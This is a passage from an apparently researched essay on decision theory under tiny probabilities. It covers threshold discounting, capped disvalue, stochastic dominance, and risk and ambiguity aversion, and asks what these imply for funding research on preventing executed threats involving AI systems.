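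A more promising version, called tail discounting, ranks all outcomes from best to worst and ignores a fixed share at each end. If that share is 1 in 10,000 and executed threats are the worst outcomes, the donor ignores the worst tenth of them and counts the other nine tenths. The result doesn't depend on how anyone divides the threats into scenarios.

But the weight of a threat then depends on what else might happen. A threat with a 1 in 20,000 chance would normally fall within the ignored share. If there were also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a sadistic dictator would do something even worse, that outcome would fill the ignored share, and the threat would count in full.

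Tail discounting also does little to discount small changes in the probability of a risk that is too likely to ignore. If the chance of an executed threat is 1 in 100 and the donor can lower it by one in a trillion, that reduction counts in full. Tarsney points out that tail discounting is just as fanatical as expected value in such cases. Ignoring small changes as well would lead to the circular trades described earlier.

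### When small chances add up

Suppose 10 million donors each have an independent 1 in 100 million chance of preventing an executed threat. Each chance is far below Buffon's threshold, so the donors ignore it and give nothing. If they had all given, they would have had nearly a 10 percent chance of preventing it. Kosonen describes a similar case in which an asteroid is heading for Earth and many defence systems each have a tiny chance of hitting it. Everyone dies because each operator ignores that chance.

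Small risks of causing harm add up too. If a million companies each run an AI system with a one-in-a-million chance of provoking an executed threat, the chance that at least one of them will provoke one is 63 percent. Kosonen compares the mistake of ignoring such risks to firing a gun into the air at a celebration. The bullet will very probably hit somebody, but the shot seems good for each person in the crowd, because each enjoys a moment of excitement and has a negligible chance of being hit.

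The donors could instead ask what they can achieve together. The right choice for each donor would then depend on how many others face a similar choice, even strangers on a distant planet. A donor with a 1 in 100 million chance should give if 10 million others can do the same, but not if she is the only one. This violates separability, the principle behind the arguments from distant places.

Despite these problems, Kosonen doesn't think ignoring small probabilities undermines longtermism, the view that the effects of our most important decisions lie mainly in the far future. She thinks it may change what longtermists should work on, though.

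### Paying to avoid a later choice

People who ignore small probabilities may also pay for something they could have had for free. Suppose a company uses Buffon's threshold, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that a rival AI system will appear. If one does, the company can leave its own system unchanged, which carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an executed threat with a million victims. Or it can replace the system, which will certainly make 10 people suffer just as badly.

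| | Leave the system unchanged | Replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone knows about a rival | 1 in 100,000 chance of a million victims, ignored | 1 in 100 chance of 10 victims |
| After a rival appears | 1 in 1,000 chance of a million victims | 10 victims for certain |

Today the company would rather leave the system unchanged, but it knows it would replace the system if a rival appeared. So it will pay to make replacement impossible, even though it could keep the system unchanged for free by not replacing it. The payment is sensible by the company's own rule, but it raises the expected number of victims from 0.1 to 10.

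Kosonen considers this kind of money pump one of the hardest problems for every version of the view. It arises because making a risk depend on another uncertain event lowers the risk's probability, which can then fall below the threshold. The company could avoid paying by making a plan and sticking to it, but it would then have to act against its preferences once a rival appeared. Fanatics have a similar weakness, as the example of the green and blue coins showed.

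### A cap on disvalue

A donor could instead count every probability in full but limit how much any amount of suffering can count. A simple way to do this is

counted badness = C × x ÷ (C + x)

where x is the number of lives of suffering and C is the cap. The table uses a cap of 1 trillion.

| Lives of suffering | Counted badness | Weight of one more life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 999 million | 99.8 percent |
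| 1 trillion | 500 billion | 25 percent |
| 10 trillion | 909 billion | 0.8 percent |
| 1 quadrillion | 999 billion | 1 in a million |
| 10²⁰ | just under 1 trillion | 1 in 10¹⁶ |

Additional suffering always matters to some degree, but once there are 10 trillion lives of suffering, another such life counts for less than a hundredth as much as the first.

The threat to 10²⁰ minds now counts for about a trillion. If p is one in a million, preventing it is worth a million on average, compared with 10 for the workers project. If p is one in a trillion, preventing it is worth only 1, so the donor chooses the workers. The donor switches to the workers when p falls below 1 in 100 billion, and making the threat more severe would hardly change that threshold. An AI system that valued suffering this way would also give a threatener little reason to keep increasing the size of its threats.

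Kosonen notes that a cap is orthodox in decision theory, because the standard axioms of expected utility theory imply that utilities have limits. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of a limit on badness, since a year of misery doesn't seem less bad because other miserable years came before it. Kosonen also points out in *Expected Value Fanaticism* that a very high cap can still lead to choices that seem fanatical. If the cap were 10²⁰ lives, for example, the donor would choose the threat project even at a probability of one in a trillion.

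### What a cap costs

Once there is enough torment, a cap makes preventing more of it almost worthless. Suppose a threat involves 10³⁴ lives of suffering. With a cap of 1 trillion lives, multiplying that suffering by a million would add only about 10⁻¹⁰ of a life to its counted badness, or about a quarter of a second of suffering if a life lasts 80 years. Kosonen describes a coin toss in which heads leads to a huge number of unhappy lives and tails gives someone a lollipop. With a cap, a second lollipop on tails can outweigh vastly more unhappy lives on heads.

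Distant suffering can also change what the donor should do. Suppose she learns that a galaxy nobody can reach contains a quadrillion lives of suffering. Sparing the 10 workers now counts for only about a hundred-thousandth of a life. Preventing the threat still reduces the total counted badness by about a billion, so even a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing it is worth about a thousandth of a life. That makes the threat project 100 times better, although the news concerned suffering that neither project could affect. In general, the donor should switch projects at

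break-even probability = 10 ÷ (C + distant suffering)

Capping disvalue can have even stranger implications when we are uncertain about the past. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that history contained 10¹⁸ lives of suffering and a 10 percent chance that it contained almost none. One policy will spare a million people if history was terrible, and another will spare 10 people if it wasn't. With the trillion-life cap, the second policy is about a million times better, even though it is less likely to work and would help far fewer people. Kosonen gives a similar example about happy lives. She also proves that capping a simple total of everyone's welfare sometimes requires choosing an option that is worse for some people and better for nobody.

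### Requiring only stochastic dominance

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2020) proposes a much less demanding rule, which forbids an option only if some alternative stochastically dominates it. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. For example, suppose one ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second dominates the first, even though the first does better on heads, because both have a half chance of paying at least $1 but only the second can pay $2.

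On its own, this rule would hardly restrict the donor. Even if the threat project had a 99 percent chance of working, it wouldn't dominate the workers project, because it might achieve nothing while the workers project is certain to help 10 people. *Infinite Ethics 101* (Sempere, 2022) calls replacing expected value with such a weak rule absurd. Sempere would keep the rule as a backup for cases where expected values break down.

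Tarsney's main result is that the rule becomes far stronger once people account for background uncertainty, which is uncertainty about how good or bad the world is in ways their choice doesn't affect. Suppose the donor adds up all the good and bad in the universe, apart from the two projects and the threat, and measures the total in lives. She is so unsure of this total that the middle half of her probability distribution, called the interquartile range, is 1 billion lives wide.

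Now choose a benchmark near the middle of that range and ask how each project affects the chance of reaching it:

1. The workers project makes the difference only if the total would otherwise fall short by less than 10 lives. The chance of landing in such a narrow gap is about 1 in 200 million.
2. The threat project makes the difference if it prevents the threat and the rest of the universe is good enough to reach the benchmark. The second condition holds about half the time.
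3. If p is one in a million, the threat project therefore has about a 1 in 2 million chance of making the difference, 100 times the chance for the workers project.

The threat project dominates only if it does at least as well as the workers project at every other benchmark. At a very high benchmark, the rest of the universe is less likely to be good enough for the threat project to make the difference. But the total is also less likely to land in the narrow gap where the workers project makes the difference. The threat project stays ahead if these two chances shrink at similar rates.

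They don't if the donor's uncertainty follows a bell curve. Far from the centre, a bell curve falls so steeply that the total is much more likely to land just below a benchmark than anywhere above it. Tarsney therefore assumes that the tails fall no faster than exponentially. He thinks this is reasonable because nobody knows an upper limit on the size of the universe. Also, if someone thinks a fat-tailed distribution might be right, that distribution dominates the tails of their overall estimate.

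### Why the effect ends

The threat project can't raise the chance of reaching any benchmark by more than p, however many minds it would spare. If p is one in a trillion, the threat project raises the chance of reaching a benchmark near the middle by less than the workers project does. Neither project then dominates, however large the threat, and the donor may choose either.

Tarsney estimates that the long shot starts to dominate at about

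threshold probability = certain benefit ÷ interquartile range

For a guaranteed benefit of 10 lives and an interquartile range of 1 billion, the threshold is about 1 in 100 million, though the exact figure depends on the shape of the distribution. If the workers project spared 10 million workers instead of 10, the threshold would rise to about 1 in 100. The rule therefore gives people more freedom when the safe option would do a lot of good.

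Tarsney also gives an example with much less background uncertainty, in which the donor is 95 percent sure of the total to within 500 lives either way. A gamble has a 50 percent chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving two lives. Its expected value is positive if the chance of saving them is above 25 percent, and it dominates doing nothing above about 25.2 percent. If the gamble might save 2,000 lives instead of two, its expected value is positive above 0.025 percent, but it dominates only above about 0.3 percent. The rule therefore closely follows expected value in the first gamble, but in the second it permits doing nothing even when the chance of saving lives is several times what expected value requires.

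Someone might object that the rule still requires some gambles that seem like Pascal's mugging, including some with less than a one-in-a-billion chance of success. Tarsney replies that the case for avoiding dominated options is much stronger than our intuitions about such gambles. He would regard the result as an important discovery about what we should do.

The argument doesn't strictly work for someone who counts only suffering. On that view, the best possible background has no suffering, and against that background the workers project could lead to a better total than the threat project ever could. So the threat project never fully dominates. It may still be more likely to reach all but the most optimistic benchmarks, but this person would need an additional principle to conclude that they must choose it.

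### What this means for donors

In 2026, Tarsney applied the test to a donor with $3,500, roughly what it costs to save one life through a public health charity. The chance that the same money would prevent human extinction this century is about 1 in 7 trillion by a cautious estimate and about 1 in 3 billion by a more optimistic one. Tarsney divides both probabilities by 100, because humanity might survive without having an astronomically good future.

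The results are about 1 in 700 trillion and 1 in 300 billion. His estimate of background uncertainty, which includes the welfare of all past animals, gives a threshold between them of roughly 1 in 100 trillion. He thinks preventing extinction probably dominates, since even a 1 in 100 chance that the optimistic estimate is right would be enough.

He doesn't think this justifies acting on every tiny probability. You might be carrying a new pathogen that could wipe out humanity, but the chance is so small that you don't need to avoid restaurants for the rest of your life.

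To apply the same test to executed threats, the donor needs to know how much her money would reduce their probability. Suppose $100 million of research would lower it by 1 in 1,000 and every dollar helped equally. Her $3,500 would then have about a 1 in 29 million chance of preventing an executed threat, far above Tarsney's threshold. If the $100 million lowered the probability by only 1 in 10 billion, her chance would be about 1 in 290 trillion, below the threshold.

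### The three rules compared

The table shows which project the original donor would choose at three values of p. The first threshold rows apply the threshold directly to p. "Either" means she may choose whichever project she likes.

| Rule | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Threat | Threat | Threat |
| Ignore probabilities below 1 in 10,000 (Buffon) | Threat | Workers | Workers |
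| Permission to ignore them (Smith), with Buffon's threshold | Threat | Either | Either |
| Ignore probabilities below 1 in 2 quadrillion (Monton) | Threat | Threat | Threat |
| Cap of 1 trillion lives, almost no distant suffering | Threat | Threat | Workers |
| Same cap, a quadrillion distant lives of suffering | Threat | Threat | Threat |
| Stochastic dominance, interquartile range of 1 billion lives | Threat | Threat | Either |
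| Stochastic dominance, interquartile range of 100 trillion lives | Threat | Threat | Threat |

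## What risk aversion implies

Many donors would turn down the threat project because their money would almost certainly achieve nothing. Others would fund it because they don't want the world to run even a small risk of vast suffering. Both choices reflect risk aversion, but of different kinds. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* distinguishes aversion to the worst states of the world, aversion to doing no good oneself, and aversion to unknown probabilities. All three are attitudes of the people deciding what to work on, not of AI systems, whose own caution affects how often they carry out threats.

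### Buchak's rule

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she has a 50 percent chance of seeing 100 and a 50 percent chance of seeing none. The second reserve offers 50 on average, but it seems reasonable for her to choose the first. Her choice would be irrational under expected value theory, because the hundredth species is worth as much to her as the first.

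The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility does allow it. Under her rule, the weight of an outcome depends on its probability and on how it ranks among the other possible outcomes:

weight of an outcome = r(chance of doing at least this well) − r(chance of doing better)

The value of a gamble is the sum of its outcomes' values, each multiplied by its weight. The function r describes the person's attitude to risk and rises continuously from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the weights are the probabilities, and the rule gives the ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², bad outcomes get more weight than their probability and good outcomes get less. Sheila's chance of 100 species then has a weight of ¼, so the second reserve is worth only 25 to her.

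Now suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing a million units of value, and otherwise nothing happens. The expected loss is 100. With r(p) = p², the weight of the loss is

r(1) − r(0.9999) = 1 − 0.9998 = 0.0002

so the weighted loss is about 200. If the loss is an executed threat, someone with this attitude has twice as much reason to worry about it as expected value implies.

### How much this helps the proponents

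Doubling the weight of a threat does little to show that threats are the largest source of suffering, because the weight of other bad outcomes nearly doubles too. In the earlier illustration, executed threats had a probability of 1 in 100,000, incidental suffering had a probability of 1 in 10, and the two contributed equally to expected suffering. With r(p) = p², the threats are weighted at 2 times their probability and the incidental suffering at 1.9 times, so the threats now contribute about 5 percent more than the incidental suffering.

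Another cautious person might use r(p) = 1 − √(1 − p). She would be slightly less cautious about a coin toss for 100 units than someone who uses p², valuing it at 29 instead of 25. But she would give more weight to a very unlikely worst outcome, because she weights the worst outcome by the square root of its probability. The 1 in 10,000 chance of losing a million would count as a loss of 10,000, and in the earlier illustration threats would count about 100 times as much as incidental suffering.

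Two people can therefore make similar choices about coin tosses and still disagree enormously about executed threats. Their disagreement depends on how steeply r rises just below certainty, and we can infer almost nothing about that from choices like Sheila's.

### Aversion to making no difference

Suppose someone can either lower the chance of the million-unit loss from 100 in a million to 99 in a million, which has an expected benefit of 1, or produce a benefit of 0.5 for certain. With r(p) = p², her choice depends on whether she applies the rule to how the world turns out or to the difference she makes.

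| How she decides | Lowering the risk | Sure benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 1 | 0.5 |
| Buchak's rule for how the world turns out | about 2 | 0.5 |
| Buchak's rule for the difference she makes | 0.000001 | 0.5 |

In the last row, she has a one-in-a-million chance of gaining a million units. She weights that gain by the square of its probability, which is one in a trillion, so it counts for only 0.000001 units.

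The same function doubles the weight of a remote loss and divides the weight of an equally remote gain by a million. Aversion to making no difference can therefore weaken the proponents' case far more than aversion to bad outcomes strengthens it. Aversion to making no difference weakens the case for preventing extinction in the same way. The philosopher Hilary Greaves told 80,000 Hours that someone who wants to be sure of making a difference shouldn't work on preventing extinction, because the chance that one person's contribution decides the outcome is minuscule. But she added that this isn't what people normally mean by risk aversion.

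### Should we care about our own difference?

A donor who buys bed nets and saves children from malaria has done something significant with her life. If she instead funds research on threats and it changes nothing, she may feel that she gave up the money for nothing. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) suggests that the wish for a meaningful life explains why many donors prefer safer projects. The paper argues that this wish isn't benevolence, the desire for the world to be better, and that someone who set out to be benevolent can't coherently find more meaning in a substitute for it. It doesn't claim that the wish is always wrong.

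One of their examples is Jon, who can help after a landslide. If the landslide is severe, he will save six people and 14 will die. If it is mild, he will save two and one will die. A Jon who wants to make the biggest difference hopes it is severe. If he were ill, it would be crazy to hope for a worse illness just so treatment could add more years to his life. Jon's hope does no harm, since he can't control the landslide and will help either way.

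Under uncertainty, though, caring about the difference one makes can lead to worse choices. The next table adapts another of their examples, in which a coin toss affects how good the world will be.

| | Heads | Tails | Difference made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | none |
| Option A | 20 | 10 | 10 for certain |
| Option B | 10 | 30 | 0 or 30 |

Option A leads to a world worth 10 or 20, and Option B to a world worth 10 or 30, each with equal chances. B stochastically dominates A, so even the undemanding rule from the last section forbids choosing A. But someone who applies r(p) = p² to the difference she makes values A at 10 and B at 7.5. She chooses A because B's good result happens to come with tails, when the world would otherwise have been worth 0.

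*Better difference-making views*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes several repairs. One is to rank each option's possible results from worst to best, then compare the results in the same position. Doing nothing gives 0 or 10, A gives 10 or 20, and B gives 10 or 30, so A adds 10 in both positions while B adds 10 and 20, and B now wins. This repair doesn't help the threat project, because lowering the risk of the million-unit loss still improves only a one-in-a-million share of the results. A drawback of most of the repairs is that the choice between two options can depend on whether a third is available. The post also warns that they could favor risky bets even more than expected value does.

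### Why everyone can end up with less

Greaves and colleagues' other main objection is that aversion to making no difference can lead a group to an outcome that all its members consider worse. In their example, Rio and Renzo can each take a safe option, which saves slightly fewer than two lives, or a risky one, which saves four lives or none. If both take the risk, one of them is certain to save four lives and the other none. Because each is averse to making no difference, both choose the safe option and together save fewer than four lives, though both would agree that saving four is better.

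The loss can be much larger with more people. Suppose there are 1,000 approaches to preventing an executed threat that would do a million units of harm, and exactly one will work, but nobody knows which. Each of 1,000 donors can either fund research on a different approach or do 100 units of good for certain. Funding research has an expected benefit of 1,000 units per donor. But if each donor applies r(p) = p² to the difference she makes herself, she values funding research at only 1 unit and chooses the sure benefit. Together the donors do 100,000 units of good, when they could have been certain of doing a million by funding all the approaches.

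These donors count every probability, unlike donors who ignore those below a threshold. They also know what the others will do and agree about the facts. Greaves and colleagues acknowledge that benevolent people can fail to get the best result for other reasons, such as false beliefs about one another's plans. But in this case they see nothing at fault except the donors' preferences.

The donors could avoid the problem by caring about the difference they make as a group, but they would then have to say who belongs to it. If the group includes everyone, they are close to caring about how the world turns out, which is what the critics recommend.

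### When risk aversion seems to favor extinction

Aversion to bad outcomes doesn't always favor preserving humanity, because a surviving civilization could become extremely miserable. Pettigrew measures the value of four possible futures in years of extraordinarily happy human life. His cautious chooser weights probabilities using r(p) = p^1.5, and so would rather see 36 species of bird for certain than take a 50% chance of seeing 100.

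| Future | Value | Probability | Contribution to expected value | Contribution with r(p) = p^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 100 trillion | 316 billion |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | about 99 percent | 99 billion | 98 billion |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 | 100 | 150 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | −1 trillion | −1.5 trillion |

By expected value, the happy future outweighs the miserable one by a factor of a hundred, so preventing extinction is clearly good. The cautious weights reverse this result, making the miserable future outweigh the happy one by a factor of almost five. Pettigrew compares two imaginary charities, one that makes extinction less likely and one that works towards a peaceful end to humanity. On these numbers, the cautious chooser should support the second.

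Most of the change comes from the happy future, whose contribution falls by a factor of about 300, while the miserable future's rises by only half. A small change in the exponent, from 1.5 to 1.4, is enough to put preventing extinction slightly ahead. Pettigrew acknowledges that it could also come out ahead if a happy future contained enough value besides pleasure, such as great art and science.

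Pettigrew extends the argument to people who aren't cautious themselves. In his example, the leader of eight climbers on one rope must decide whether to attempt a dangerous stretch, and has no time to ask the others. Five would go on and three would turn back. He thinks she should turn back, because someone who might harm others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Since most people are cautious, and future people probably will be too, he argues that even a donor who doesn't mind risk may have to choose cautiously on their behalf.

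Pettigrew doesn't endorse the conclusion. Many people will take it as a sign that the moral views behind the argument are mistaken, and he remains agnostic. He says he doesn't want the paper to change where anyone gives money.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that the climbers' leader may simply have a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent. They also think that Pettigrew's approach fails when our choices affect who will exist. Suppose a woman can either have a child now, who is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy and will grow up cautious, or wait and have a different child, who will certainly have a satisfactory life but will grow up to love risk. Pettigrew's approach then implies that whichever child she has, she should have had the other, because the cautious child would prefer the certain outcome and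 the risk-loving child would prefer the gamble.

Their most important reply for the debate about threats is that someone can make a miserable future less likely without extinction, by trying to make a long future better. If this reduces the chance of misery as much as extinction would, it is the better option whatever one's attitude to risk. Attempts to bring about extinction could also make misery more likely, for example by causing wars that people survive, and Kowalczyk and Venkatesh warn that the idea might be dangerous.

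This reply supports the kind of work proponents recommend, since preventing executed threats is one way to make a long future less miserable. But it doesn't show that threats are the main danger. The misery in Pettigrew's example might come from a small group enslaving everyone else, and Kowalczyk and Venkatesh mention permanent totalitarianism and factory farming.

### A problem with ranking outcomes

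Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also describe a case in which Buchak's rule makes a chance to prevent a bad gamble look harmful. Suppose a distant planet has a 30 percent chance of becoming a dystopia worth −100 and a 70 percent chance of becoming a utopia worth 100. With r(p) = p², this gamble is worth −2, so it would be slightly better if no civilization arose there, which is worth 0. Now suppose that waiting gives us a 50 percent chance of being able to prevent that civilization. The possible results are then −100 with a 15 percent chance, 0 with a 50 percent chance and 100 with a 35 percent chance. The value is

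(1 − 0.85²) × (−100) + 0.35² × 100 = −27.75 + 12.25 = −15.5

A coin toss between something worth −2 and something worth 0 is apparently worth −15.5. A research project with a 50 percent chance of removing the gamble would therefore seem harmful, even though removing it is an improvement. The new middle outcome reduces the weight on the utopia more than the weight on the dystopia.

This violates a principle that philosophers call betweenness. If you are indifferent between two options, you should also be indifferent to letting a coin choose between them. Bottomley and Williamson (2024), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, consider the principle compelling and object that Buchak's rule breaks it. They also think expected utility theory is too strict, because it forbids some reasonable kinds of caution. Their alternative is weighted-linear utility, in which the weight of an outcome depends on how good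 it is, not on how it ranks:

value = (p₁w₁u₁ + p₂w₂u₂ + …) ÷ (p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + …)

Here u is the value of each outcome, p its probability and w its weight. If losing a million units has a weight of 2 and losing nothing has a weight of 1, the 1 in 10,000 chance of the loss again counts as a loss of about 200. But a coin toss between two gambles can never be worth more than both or less than both.

The two philosophers also oppose fanaticism in *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (2024). Buchak's rule doesn't prevent it by itself, because r gives every positive probability some weight, and a large enough gain can make up for a small weight. Weighted-linear utility can prevent it for gains. Suppose outcomes worth up to a million have a weight of 1, and the weight of better outcomes falls in inverse proportion to their value. A one-in-a-trillion chance of any gain, however large, is then worth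 at most about a millionth of a unit.

When a gamble includes both gains and losses, these particular weights can make it look worse after its best outcome improves. Suppose a gamble has a 75 percent chance of losing a million and a 25 percent chance of gaining a million, which is worth −500,000. If the possible gain rises to a billion, its weight falls to 1 in 1,000, and the gamble is worth about −666,000.

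This kind of caution also does not prevent fanaticism about losses. A cautious person gives worse outcomes at least as much weight as better ones, so even an unlikely loss can outweigh any certain harm if it is large enough. A sceptic who wants to ignore remote threats of vast suffering needs to give less weight to extreme losses as well, which is the opposite of aversion to bad outcomes.

### Aversion to unknown probabilities

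The rules so far assume that people know the probabilities, or at least have a single estimate of each. Suppose one urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. You choose a colour, draw a ball from either urn, and win $100 if the ball is that colour. Many people prefer the first urn whichever colour they choose. This preference is called ambiguity aversion, and it differs from ordinary risk aversion because the possible prizes are the same and nothing suggests that either colour is more common in the second urn.

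One model that Greaves and colleagues use starts with a range of probabilities. It takes the best and worst expected values in the range and combines them:

value = (1 − α) × best expected value + α × worst expected value

A person with α above 0.5 gives more weight to the worst case than to the best. Suppose the chance of losing a million units to an executed threat lies anywhere between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 1,000. The expected loss is then between 1 and 1,000 units, and someone with α = 0.75 counts it as about 750, compared with about 500 if she used the midpoint. Aversion to ambiguity about how the world turns out can therefore strengthen the proponents' case, much as aversion to bad outcomes does.

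Aversion to ambiguity about the difference one makes can weaken the case for research on the threat. Suppose research would reduce the chance of the threat by a tenth, wherever in its range that chance lies. The research then has an expected benefit between 0.1 and 100, while the alternative has a sure benefit of 40.

| What she judges, with α = 0.75 | Research | Sure benefit |
|---|---|---|
| How the world turns out | 75 | 40 |
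| The difference she makes | 25 | 40 |

The research does the most good in the first row's pessimistic case, where threats are likely, and almost nothing in the second row's, where threats are very unlikely.

The first row depends on the research working equally well across the whole range. Research on threats might not, since nobody knows how much it would reduce the risk, and it could backfire. It could then make the total value of the world more ambiguous, although Greaves and colleagues see no particular reason to think that efforts to prevent extinction make that value more ambiguous rather than less.

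Greaves and colleagues object less strongly to ambiguity aversion about one's own difference than to the corresponding risk aversion, because ambiguity aversion doesn't have to violate stochastic dominance. But it can still leave a group worse off. Suppose two people each bet on one of the urns, one on red and the other on black, and the same draw decides both bets if they choose the same urn. A win saves 10 lives with the known urn and the equivalent of 10.5 with the unknown one. If they think the chance of either colour in the unknown urn is between 40 and 60 percent, each prefers the known urn once α is above about 0.62. Together they then save 10 lives for certain, when both choosing the unknown urn would have saved the equivalent of 10.5 for certain.

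Ambiguity aversion also gives familiar charities less support than it may seem to. Trials can measure how many children bed nets save, but not how those children's survival will affect the distant future. A donor who counts all the consequences of her gift may find the long-run effects of bed nets at least as ambiguous as those of research on threats.
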